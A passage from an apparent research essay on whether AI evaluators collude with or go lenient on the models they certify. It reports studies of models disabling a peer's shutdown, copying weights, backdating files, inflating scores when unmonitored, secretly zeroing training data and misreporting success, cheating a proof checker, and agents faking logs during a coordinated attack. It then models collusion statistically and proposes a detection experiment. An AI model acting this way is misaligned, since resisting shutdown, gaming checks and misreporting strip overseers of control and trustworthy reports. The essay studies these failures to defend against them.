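If ordinary leniency is the same in both versions, the subtraction removes it and leaves only the leniency that depends on what would happen to the peer.

The monitored and unmonitored conditions tested whether a model would behave well only under observation. In the monitored condition, the company said that people would review the model's decisions and that it would retrain or replace evaluators that broke the rules. In the other, it said that nobody was monitoring the process. Some models followed the rules when they expected monitoring but inflated the scores or skipped the shutdown when they didn't. Because the monitored condition combined observation with a threat, the comparison doesn't establish which one made those models comply. But it suggests that an evaluator's good behavior under close supervision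 may be weak evidence of how it would behave unsupervised.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the most striking rates, which come from an earlier version of the study with seven models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials, and in one case changed the file's date so it would qualify for the move. Every model gave some protection even to peers that had treated it badly, but much more to trusted peers.

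Those two rates measure tampering with settings and files, but a bad certificate would be more like the inflated scores. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and stated in its reasoning that this would lift the peer above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate reporting against protecting its partner.

Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An evaluator that did this would be a nuisance, and could obstruct oversight if it did so often, but it would not be issuing a false certificate.

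Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team did not know why the models behaved this way. They might be playing a role or imitating stories in their training data. They might be applying what they learned in safety training about avoiding harm too broadly. Or they might really want to preserve other models. The researchers also warned that agents might become reluctant to recommend shutdowns or flag failures (Fortune, 2026). That reluctance would be a problem for an overseer whichever explanation was right.

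### Ruling out simpler explanations

Some apparent resistance to shutdown comes from confusing instructions. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to avoid its own shutdown, and found that the model had been told both to allow the shutdown and to solve some maths problems, which it could not do once it was off.

The peer-preservation scenarios don't have quite this conflict, since the model could finish its work without the peer, but agents could misunderstand them in other ways. The notice about the closing server told the agent to move "all essential files" before adding that only recent ones qualified, and an agent might reasonably think a model's weights were essential. The standard prompt also told agents to keep working until there was nothing left to do and not to ask for permission, which may have encouraged them to take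 initiative.

A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, changed these features of the scenarios one at a time. In one control, either the company said it no longer needed any of the files, including the weights, or the user told the agent not to transfer anything. In the scoring tasks, the added instructions required grades to follow the data. An agent that still protected its peer could hardly have misunderstood what the company wanted.

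Another control replaced the weights with a slightly larger and more recent customer database, which the company said it didn't need either. If agents rescued the database as often as the weights, they would probably be reluctant to delete valuable files in general. If they rescued the weights more often, concern for the peer would explain the difference.

The researchers also varied who the peer was. Originally, each agent's peer came from its own model family, Gemini or Claude. In the follow-up, Gemini models also met peers called Claude, Llama and the fictional Alpha, and Claude Haiku 4.5 met Gemini, Llama and Alpha. An agent that protects peers because similar training gave them a shared goal should have less reason to protect models from other families, whereas general concern for other models should extend to all of them. However, the researchers changed only the names, and an agent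 might not infer much about a peer's goals from its name.

Another variation replaced the trust games with a record of conversations about weather, travel, languages and astronomy. The peer had done the agent no favours in them, so protection would be harder to explain as repayment. The researchers also removed the prompt that encouraged initiative and replaced OpenBrain with the names of real AI companies.

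In another test, the agent could save either the peer's weights or the files of a human partner, Sarah Chen, but not both. The peer and Chen each had a trust score of 9.5. In some runs, the agent moved company files to make room for both the weights and her files, so the researchers rearranged the servers to prevent this.

The paper's full title states its overall conclusion that models resist other models' shutdown "in defiance of user instructions". Kahn reports that the behaviour also appeared in ordinary software, where Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied a peer's weights while running in Gemini CLI, a tool that companies use to build agents. In one of these runs, the agent updated the date on the weights so that they would qualify for transfer, then told the user it had done so because of the peer's high trust score. The agent disobeyed openly, whereas a colluding evaluator would need to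 help its peer and leave that help out of its report.

The new setup was not perfectly realistic because the researchers used a fake weights file. In 16 cases, agents discovered that the file contained almost nothing but zeros, and twice they found the script that faked its size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour after these discoveries, but an agent that knows the weights are fake is not protecting another model.

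### Another model's presence

Knowing of a peer can also affect how a model responds to its own shutdown. Yang (*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, ICML 2026 workshop) had GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 each judge itself without knowing of a peer, judge itself knowing of one, and judge the peer. When the models knew of a peer, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Yang sorted the four models into those that worked around the rules, those that refused on principle and those that complied.

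Potter and colleagues had seen a similar effect. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer present and 1% of trials without one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were gone, its peer would lose a partner.

An evaluator that certifies its successor may hasten its own retirement, so if it wanted to stay in service, it would have a reason to fail the successor. It would give a falsely favourable verdict only if its concern for the successor outweighed that reason.

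### Loyalty among AIs

Independent researchers later repeated the peer-preservation experiments on five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. They tested only the kinds of misconduct for which the original results were statistically significant. In most scenarios the results went in the same direction as before, with models protecting their peers and protecting cooperative peers more.

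The sizes were less stable. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results from those it had published when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup. The model's provider may have changed something in the meantime. The 99.7% figure came from Gemini 3 Flash, so it is better to treat it as a measurement of one setup at one time than as a lasting fact about the model.

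The replication also tested whether models are especially loyal to other AIs. The researchers kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the peer with a human employee, whom the company would fire for a low score. Across the four models, they found no significant difference between the protection given to people and to AIs.

This makes loyalty among AIs a poor explanation for the results, since a model that sides with its own kind should protect an AI more than a person. A simpler explanation is that models dislike giving a score that will get a person fired or an AI switched off, especially one they have worked well with. A teacher who rounds up a failing mark may feel the same reluctance. The comparison doesn't rule out small differences, or AI-specific loyalty in other situations.

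This is only partly reassuring for overseers. A model with no sense of solidarity can still inflate a score, and a general reluctance to cause harm could extend to every model it judges, including one from another developer. The models may also have understood what they were doing. An AI classifier found that in 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved to protect a peer, its reasoning acknowledged that this conflicted with its instructions and offered a justification.

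More capable models may be less likely to protect their peers. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally did so less, though the decline was uneven. More reasoning had no consistent effect. It made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 protect theirs less.

These evaluators all graded performance, judging a peer's profits, its answers to factual questions or the originality of its word associations. The closest thing to a test of values used fictional "harmful" answers, where "harmful" meant related to the colour red. Saving a peer that fails such a test does little harm. An evaluator that cares about harm might be far less willing to save a peer it believes would hurt people.

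The consequences also differed from those in most alignment assessments. A model that fails an assessment is more likely to face further training or a delayed release than deletion, and Anthropic tells Claude that it will try to preserve the weights of models it retires. An evaluator's concern for the model it judges should weaken if it believes the model will come to little harm.

Some models object to retraining. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro learned that a training run would remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and believed that this would take away the model's ability to withdraw consent. It intervened in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. In one covert case, it replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs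 that the situation might be a test, which makes it harder to know what it would do in a real laboratory.

### Expecting something in return

Self-interest could also explain the effect of past cooperation, since a peer that repaid favours in 47 rounds of games might repay another one. But it does not easily explain why every model gave some protection to peers that had almost always taken advantage of it, because an agent looking for a return has little reason to help such a partner.

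AI agents can gain from helping one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki while working on a web-search task, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Each could benefit almost immediately from what the others posted.

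An evaluator would usually have to wait longer for its reward. Suppose that lying has an expected cost c, mainly from the risk that the overseers find out. A favour worth b, which the subject returns with probability p, makes the lie worthwhile only if

p × b > c.

This motive depends heavily on how the developer assigns evaluations. In a sequence like Anthropic's, where each model reviews the next, p should be low because the subject judges its own successor and may never judge the evaluator. If two models regularly check each other's work, each can return the favour, and p could be much higher.

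### Agents that reported each other

The best evidence against a general tendency to cover up comes from Google DeepMind. Its researchers set 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures and warned them that they would get no credit for trying to get around the proof checker. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents had honestly solved 37 problems when one of them found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make it trivially true. The checker accepted the fake proofs, and the system stored them in a shared library, where other agents learned the trick. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34.

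Fourteen agents cheated, including five that had at first refused. But 24 refused to cheat and protested without being told to, and the other 62 never noticed. One protester warned its peers that the proofs were fake and stopped working. Another confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Some asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheaters.

tbreak points out that the agents had the same weights and core instructions, and differed mainly in the mathematical personas that the researchers had assigned at random. Even so, they divided into cheats and whistleblowers, and did so again in repeated runs. Evidently a model does not automatically protect another copy of itself.

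The whistleblowers had their own reasons to complain, though. The first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else, so cheats were taking problems that honest agents were still working on. An evaluator would not normally lose anything by passing a bad model. The cheats also faced a loss of credit, which is much milder than the shutdown that Potter and colleagues threatened. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) notes that the agents could report cheating but could not punish it, so a complaint was unlikely to seriously harm a peer.

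The study also provides little evidence about agents that notice cheating and keep quiet, the closest equivalent to a colluding evaluator. None of its four groups includes such agents, but any that didn't write down what they had noticed would have looked just like the 62 that never noticed.

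## Leniency without a hidden goal

An honest evaluator can be as lenient as a colluding one, so overseers need to know how lenient honest evaluators are, and why, before they treat a lenient verdict as a sign of collusion.

An honest evaluator may favour work it takes to be its own, which researchers call self-preference. It may share the blind spots of the model it judges because the two had similar training. It may also adopt that model's interpretation of events while reading a long transcript.

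### Favouring its own work

To test Mythos Preview for self-preference, Anthropic had it grade how safely an agent behaved in artificial transcripts. In some of them, the agent did something plainly unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt sometimes attributed the transcript to Claude and sometimes to another frontier model. A small Claude model, different from any of the models used as graders, had actually produced every transcript, so any difference in scores had to come from the attribution.

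Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured supposed Claude transcripts by less than 0.2 points out of ten, and an earlier version of Mythos Preview by less than 0.1, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haiku 4.5 favoured them more, especially when its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude. Sonnet 4.6 showed a noticeable bias in three of the four versions of the test.

Later models have not steadily improved on this. Anthropic saw the tendency again in Opus 4.7, and in September it reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 with a clear bias, averaging 0.1 points. The grader could be very slightly generous to everyone, which would hardly matter, or it could be marking up one transcript in fifty by five points, which might hide something serious.

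Self-preference is easy to overestimate, because a model that rates its own work highly may simply have done good work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having models select story elements instead of writing. Ten models each picked the 20 elements they judged best for a story from a ready-made set of 200, and repeated this 30 times. All ten then scored all 300 selections without being told which model had made each one. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The overall preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

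It came back when they told the judges whose work they were reading. The researchers paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally, and described each as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, whether or not this was true. They then fitted

score = β₀ + β_L × (label says "own") + β_A × (really its own) + β_LA × (both),

with adjustments for each judge and selection. The label was worth 0.43 points. Real authorship was worth 0.02 and the combination −0.01, neither distinguishable from zero. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label. Most raised the score for their own supposed work and lowered it for everyone else's, but Claude Opus 4.7 only did the raising and GPT-5.5 only the lowering.

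When the judges rated research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility, so it did not always make the judges more lenient. Novelty and feasibility are also matters of taste, and Chae and colleagues leave open whether labels have the same effect on questions with a right answer.

Difficult questions can also produce an appearance of self-preference, since a judge that can't tell which answer is right may pick its own for no special reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only the excess,

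P(judge prefers its own wrong answer) − P(judge prefers a similar model's wrong answer).

According to Chae and colleagues, that study put roughly 90% of the self-preference it measured down to the judge's uncertainty.

Still, models strongly associate their own names with good things. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran about 20,000 queries on four widely used models and found that the models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. Word association is very different from grading a transcript, but this preference may help explain why a label alone can change a score.

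### Judging an action it has just taken

The bias can be much larger when a model judges something it did earlier in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for software bugs and then rate whether the patches were correct. The models rated the same patches both in the conversation where they had written them and in a new conversation, where the patch was part of the user's message. Software tests showed which patches worked.

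In a new conversation, the models rated a working patch higher than a broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they had written the patch in their previous turn, and to 89% when they wrote and rated it in a single reply. In these two cases, the models gave higher ratings mainly to broken patches.

The effect extended to safety judgments. In one setting, it made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a malicious instruction planted in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. More reasoning did not consistently help.

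Merely telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. Average scores under different stated authors were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. This result and that of Chae and colleagues are both compatible with a modest effect from labels, although they appear to conflict. Half a point in ten is 5%, and the 0.43 points Chae and colleagues found on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range. The big errors came from having a model act and then judge that action in the same conversation.

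Khullar and colleagues note that their models were very unlikely to be scheming, and conclude that a failure that looks like collusion may not be decisive evidence of scheming. They add that overseers who rule out scheming have not ruled out such failures.

A developer can largely avoid this bias by moving the transcript to a new conversation, as most alignment assessments already do. An investigator model that scores a session it has just run may be an exception, because it wrote half of the transcript. Developers may also miss the problem in testing. When the monitor rated another model's patches, it did equally well in every format, so a test on stored examples would have made it look more reliable than it was on its own work.

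### Errors that coincide

Hiding the author's name is no help if the evaluator has the same blind spot as the subject.

Two good models will agree on the questions they both get right, so a measure of how far their errors coincide has to exclude those questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models choosing among them independently and at random would agree a third of the time. The overlap was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and for models that were individually accurate. Some of it may be innocent, because one wrong answer is often closer to correct than the others, and a good model is more likely to choose it.

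*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between how capable models are and how similar their mistakes are, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. This is awkward for developers, who want to use their most capable models as evaluators. Harder questions explained little of the correlation. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture may not be enough to make errors more varied.

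Developers often try to compensate for unreliable judges by using several and keeping only verdicts that enough of them agree on. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges shared errors on several datasets and in 73 alternative panels, with different prompts, model families, providers and training runs. The paper proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to err together.

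A different kind of judge may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", which mark work against a list of criteria more cheaply and quickly. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev. The researchers could not say why. Both kinds of judge might read criteria too literally, have learned similar assumptions in training, or be reluctant to award top marks. The language models marked work lower than human raters did, so a shared error need not be lenient. A shared error produces a false certificate when it makes the evaluator miss a fault that the subject has.

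A grader is more likely to be lenient about a fault when the fault is a matter of values and the two models have learned similar ones. Anthropic faced this possibility when it had Opus 4.6 score how well Mythos Preview followed Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic acknowledged that a model might score well just because it reasons like its grader. It did not think the effect was large, and cited its self-preference testing.

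But a test that changes only the stated author can't detect this problem. A grader that excuses an action because it would have done the same will excuse it whether the prompt names Claude or another model as the author. It will inflate both scores equally, so the measured bias will be zero.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face provides the best real example of AI evaluators siding with the agents they studied. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI must break into a program through one specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and many worked together to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

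Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what had happened. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the length of the transcripts to 10,000 novels. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed their own sub-agents and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

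Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Nearly all the rest were copies of an internal OpenAI research model that the investigators could not query. Sol was therefore mostly judging another model's conduct, and sometimes its own.

Many of the analysts' failures were ordinary mistakes. One left a lot of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some of the attackers had learned to fake the record of the commands they ran. Sol found 96 transcripts with faked records but missed several cases, probably because the technique was complicated and ran in the background.

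The investigators also noticed that Sol often uncritically took on the perspective of whichever agent it was reading about. One attacker had used stolen credentials to open a malicious pull request (a proposed code change) in a private Hugging Face repository, and had given it an innocent-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the episode never made clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

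The investigators had another analyst review the episode. It replied that the first account might have overstated the concern, because the attacker had approval from "the board" and, as far as it knew, might also have had the repository owner's approval. "The board" was the message board the attackers were using to coordinate. Albergotti likens this to excusing a bank robber because the rest of the gang had agreed to the robbery.

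This may have been one of the worst cases of its kind. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. He gives a malicious pull request with a misleading description as a representative example of the most severe cases. If an analyst could soften its account of that case, the investigators had reason to wonder whether the anecdotes they never checked had been softened too.

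METR did not see either analyst plainly lie and had no specific evidence that either had deliberately played down the deception. But the investigators acknowledged that they were "not robust to the possibility" of deceptive analysis, and they were not confident that they would have caught Sol lying. Sol had already cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made collusion more salient to it.

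METR worried that the analysts had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were, and had been too charitable about their motives. An analyst absorbed in the attackers' project might easily do both. The exaggeration is some evidence against collusion, because an analyst trying to protect the attackers would have little reason to make the attack look more formidable.

The attackers had picked up one another's aims in much the same way. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought it would help their peers. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations. METR did not investigate whether this caused the behaviour. If it did, the same training might also make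 a model that is judging another agent too ready to believe what that agent says about itself.

Better prompts improved the analysis somewhat. The investigators still thought that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, although no person could have read that much in six days.

### Telling bias from collusion

Readers can't tell from the pull request alone why the analysts were lenient. An experiment could show why if it changed what matters to a colluding evaluator and kept the evidence the same.

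Suppose that researchers collect transcripts containing faults that people have already confirmed. An evaluator passes or fails each transcript in a new conversation. The researchers vary three parts of its instructions:

- **Author:** a model from the evaluator's own family produced the transcript, or another developer's model did.
- **Consequence:** if the subject fails, its developer will retrain it to remove the behaviour, or the verdict will have no effect on it.
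- **Observation:** people will check the verdict, or nobody will.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. The table has invented figures for four of them, to show what each explanation predicts. Each figure is the percentage of faulty transcripts that the evaluator passes, assuming that it would pass 10% through ordinary mistakes.

| Explanation | Own family, retraining, unchecked | Other family, retraining, unchecked | Own family, no effect, unchecked | Own family, retraining, checked |
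|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Shared blind spot | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Taking the subject's viewpoint | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Collusion over a shared goal | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Collusion out of concern for any subject | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

The "own family, retraining, unchecked" column is the closest to how developers use evaluators now, and every explanation predicts the same figure there. Lenient verdicts in that condition, however many, therefore give overseers no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

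Researchers can distinguish self-preference from a blind spot by changing a transcript's author. That doesn't help distinguish self-preference from collusion over a shared goal, because both would lead the evaluator to favour its own model family, so researchers also need to change the consequence of failing the transcript. If the evaluator passes the transcript when failing it would lead to retraining but fails it otherwise, it has shown that it can detect the fault.

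Even so, an honest evaluator might respond to the consequence. It could reasonably want stronger evidence before giving a verdict that will do more harm, as a jury might with a graver charge. An honest evaluator might also respond to observation, by reading more carefully when it expects a check. The sign of collusion to look for is a combination: leniency that appears when the subject has something to lose and shrinks when people will check. If L is the pass rate in each condition, then for transcripts from the evaluator's own family the researchers can calculate

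D = (L_retraining, unchecked − L_no effect, unchecked) − (L_retraining, checked − L_no effect, checked).

An evaluator that is lenient only because it requires stronger evidence for a serious verdict should be equally lenient whether or not anyone is checking, so its leniency cancels out. Extra care under observation also cancels out if it improves verdicts equally with and without a consequence. With the invented figures, and a 10% pass rate when there is a check but no consequence, collusion gives D = (30 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 20 percentage points, while the three kinds of honest leniency give zero.

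With 200 transcripts in each condition, the standard error of D would be about 5 points, so an effect of 20 points would stand out. An evaluator that colluded on only one faulty transcript in fifty would produce an effect of 2 points. Detecting that effect as reliably would take roughly 15,000 transcripts per condition, or somewhat fewer if the researchers used the same transcripts in every condition. People would have to confirm the faults in all of them.

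Researchers have already tried parts of this design. Chae and colleagues varied the stated author, Lynch and colleagues varied what a verdict would do to future models, and the peer-preservation experiments varied both the threat of shutdown and the monitoring. Because the monitoring in those experiments came with a threat to the evaluator, a cleaner version would tell the evaluator that it will be checked without threatening to punish it.

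Changing the author, the stakes or the audience does not separate a blind spot from a borrowed viewpoint, since neither depends on them. Researchers could tell the two apart by rewriting each transcript as a plain log of actions, without the subject's explanations. An evaluator that had been taken in by the explanations should then become stricter, while one with a blind spot should still miss the fault. The log would have to keep the evidence of wrongdoing, which is difficult when that evidence is in the subject's reasoning.

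The evaluator may also not believe the labels. It might recognise another Claude model's style whatever the prompt says, so the researchers should vary the real author as well as the stated one, as Chae and colleagues did. The researchers should also include sessions that the evaluator conducted itself, because Khullar and colleagues found that stored examples can hide a bias.

Observation is the hardest condition to make believable. An evaluator told that nobody will check its verdict may reasonably suspect that the researchers will. If it has a hidden goal and suspects a test, it can judge honestly in all eight conditions, and D will be zero. A large D is therefore much stronger evidence of collusion than a D of zero is of honesty. But a large D could also mean that the model took "nobody will check" as a cue to act like an AI that misbehaves in secret. Less obvious cues, such as a description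 of the review process in the evaluator's working files, would make both problems less likely.

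## What a favourable verdict from a suspect evaluator is worth

An evaluator that behaves well in every test may still collude, so overseers have to decide how much weight to give its approval of another model. Part of the answer depends on probability. Economists have studied another part for forty years, because companies and governments also rely on inspectors who may side with the people they inspect.

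### The chance that a certified model is misaligned

Let p be the chance, before any evaluation, that the subject is misaligned. An honest evaluator passes a misaligned subject by mistake with probability m, its miss rate, and fails a sound one with probability f, its false-alarm rate. Let q be the chance that the evaluator colludes if the subject is misaligned. A misaligned subject passes if the evaluator colludes, or if it is honest and misses the problem:

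P(pass | misaligned) = q + (1 − q)m.

A sound subject passes with probability 1 − f, assuming that a colluding evaluator treats sound subjects as an honest one would. By Bayes' rule,

P(misaligned | pass) = p[q + (1 − q)m] / (p[q + (1 − q)m] + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 10%, m = 10% and f = 5%. Of 1,000 subjects, 100 are misaligned and 900 are sound. An honest evaluator passes 10 of the misaligned subjects and 855 of the sound ones, so a subject that passes has a 1.2% chance of being misaligned. If q is 10%, 19 misaligned subjects pass and the chance rises to 2.2%. If q is 90%, 91 pass and the chance is 9.6%, close to the 10% chance before the evaluation.

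A more skilful evaluator barely helps once collusion is likely. If it never missed a fault by accident, the 9.6% would fall only to 9.5%. However good the evaluator is at spotting faults, a pass can reduce the odds of misalignment by at most a factor of (1 − f)/q, which is 9.5 when q is 10%. To get the risk after a pass below 2%, overseers would need q to be below about 8%.

Collusion also makes failures harder to interpret. The honest evaluator fails 90 misaligned subjects and 45 sound ones. With q at 90%, the evaluator fails 9 misaligned subjects and the same 45 sound ones. Overseers who investigated those failures would find that five in six were false alarms and might well conclude that the evaluator was too strict.

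### When evaluator and subject go wrong together

The quantity q is the chance that the evaluator is bad *given that the subject is misaligned*, which can be very different from the overall chance that the evaluator is bad. In both columns below, 100 of 1,000 evaluators would cover for any misaligned subject, and 100 of 1,000 subjects are misaligned. The columns differ only in how often a bad evaluator is paired with a misaligned subject.

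| Out of 1,000 pairs | Unrelated faults (q = 10%) | Related faults (q = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 10 | 90 |
| Only the subject bad | 90 | 10 |
| Only the evaluator bad | 90 | 10 |
| Neither bad | 810 | 890 |
| Misaligned subjects that pass | 19 | 91 |
| Sound subjects that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a passed subject is misaligned | 2.2% | 9.6% |

An overseer could therefore be right that only one evaluator in ten is bad and still be badly wrong about what a pass is worth. When evaluator and subject are equally likely to be bad, as here, and ρ is the correlation between their faults,

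q = p + ρ(1 − p).

The correlation of about 0.89 in the right-hand column is extreme, but even a correlation of 0.3 gives q = 37% and a 4.8% chance that a subject that passes is misaligned, four times the figure for an honest evaluator. The real q should be somewhat lower than this formula gives, because a misaligned evaluator may not want to protect the subject.

Shared training is the most obvious reason the evaluator and the new model might both be misaligned. A predecessor that learned from much of the same data as a misaligned new model may well have the same hidden goal. The evaluator is therefore least trustworthy when the new model is misaligned, which is when overseers most need an accurate verdict.

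Adding a second evaluator helps only if its faults differ from the first's. In the right-hand column, the first evaluator has passed 91 misaligned subjects and 855 sound ones. A second evaluator with the same hidden goal would pass the same 90 misaligned subjects that the first one covered for, and so would twenty such evaluators. The second evaluator also fails about 43 sound subjects by mistake, so the chance that a passed subject is misaligned rises slightly, from 9.6% after one pass to 10.0% after two.

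Now suppose that the second evaluator is just as likely to be bad as before, but its faults are unrelated to those of the first evaluator or the subject. It passes 19% of the 91 misaligned subjects, or about 17, and the chance that a subject passed by both evaluators is misaligned falls to 2.1%.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* argues that independence is a property of the system around an auditing model, not of the model itself, and recommends strict rules on what the auditor sees and when it may change its mind. Such rules would help against an evaluator that is too easily persuaded, like the analysts METR used. They would help less if training has already given both models the same goal. Even without a common goal, models given similar inputs can make correlated choices, as *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) states in its title. Overseers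 who want several models to check random transcripts should therefore pick the transcripts with an ordinary random number generator.

### Paying a supervisor to report

So far q has been a given number. With human inspectors, economists try to explain it by asking what the inspector gains from silence.

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes organisations with three levels: a principal who wants work done well, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who sees more of the work than the principal can. The examples include a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter, and the economics profession, a PhD adviser and a PhD student. When one AI certifies another, the overseers are the principal, the evaluator is the supervisor and the subject is the agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes the general case for applying principal-agent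 analysis to AI systems, since checking delegated work takes resources and agents may distort what they reveal.

In Tirole's main illustration, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the company. If the worker can't secretly pay the engineer, the company can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie. But if secret payments are possible and the engineer can forge evidence, the reports become worthless. Whatever the company offers for a good report, the engineer reports few faults and the two share the proceeds. Tirole concludes that the company would not hire such an engineer.

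The conclusion depends on the company never learning the true quality of the pieces. If the company later sees evidence of their quality, it can tie the engineer's pay to that evidence. Overseers are in a similar position if a certified model's later conduct shows whether the certificate was right, though by then they may already have released the model.

In the better-known version of the model, published in 1986, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. An engineer who has found faults may hand over the evidence or claim to have found nothing. Such a supervisor is worth hiring, at a price. In simplified form, the reward w for handing over evidence has to satisfy

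w > k × B,

where B is what the agent would lose from an honest report, and so the most the agent would pay for silence. The fraction k allows for the fact that secret payments often take awkward forms, such as favours, and are worth less to the supervisor than they cost the agent.

Suppose that dismissal would cost the worker 100 and that k is 0.8. The worker would pay the engineer up to 100 to hide a fault, which is worth 80 to the engineer, so the company has to offer more than 80 for evidence of faults. If each concealed fault costs the company 300, the reward is worth paying. But if dismissal would cost the worker 500, the reward would have to exceed 400, and the company would do better to put up with the fault.

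Supervisors can also collude before there is any evidence to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include the case where an agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. An investigator model that deliberately probes its subject less thoroughly than it could acts much like that supervisor.

### Evidence that an evaluator cannot forge

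The value of a certificate depends a good deal on whether the evaluator can forge evidence or only hide it. Economists call evidence hard if nobody can fake it and soft if it rests on someone's word. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard evidence and subjective assessment as an example of soft evidence. A transcript of the subject copying itself to an unauthorised server is hard evidence, as long as the evaluator can't edit it, while an evaluator's opinion that the subject seems sincere is soft.

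An evaluator can therefore support a fail with hard evidence, but a pass is mostly a statement that the evaluator found nothing seriously wrong. The supervisor in Tirole's model can always make that statement, whether or not it is true.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory of AI agents on a similar asymmetry. A model can hide an ability by doing badly on a test, but it can't fake one it lacks. In one example, a developer uses test results to decide what a model may do. If more capable models are less biased, the developer can do as well as if it knew each model's abilities and biases. If they are more biased, testing doesn't help, and the developer can do no better than give every model the same permissions.

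A misaligned model can fake good values for the length of a test, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. This makes a certificate of values weaker than a certificate of skill, even when the evaluator is honest.

### An outside auditor

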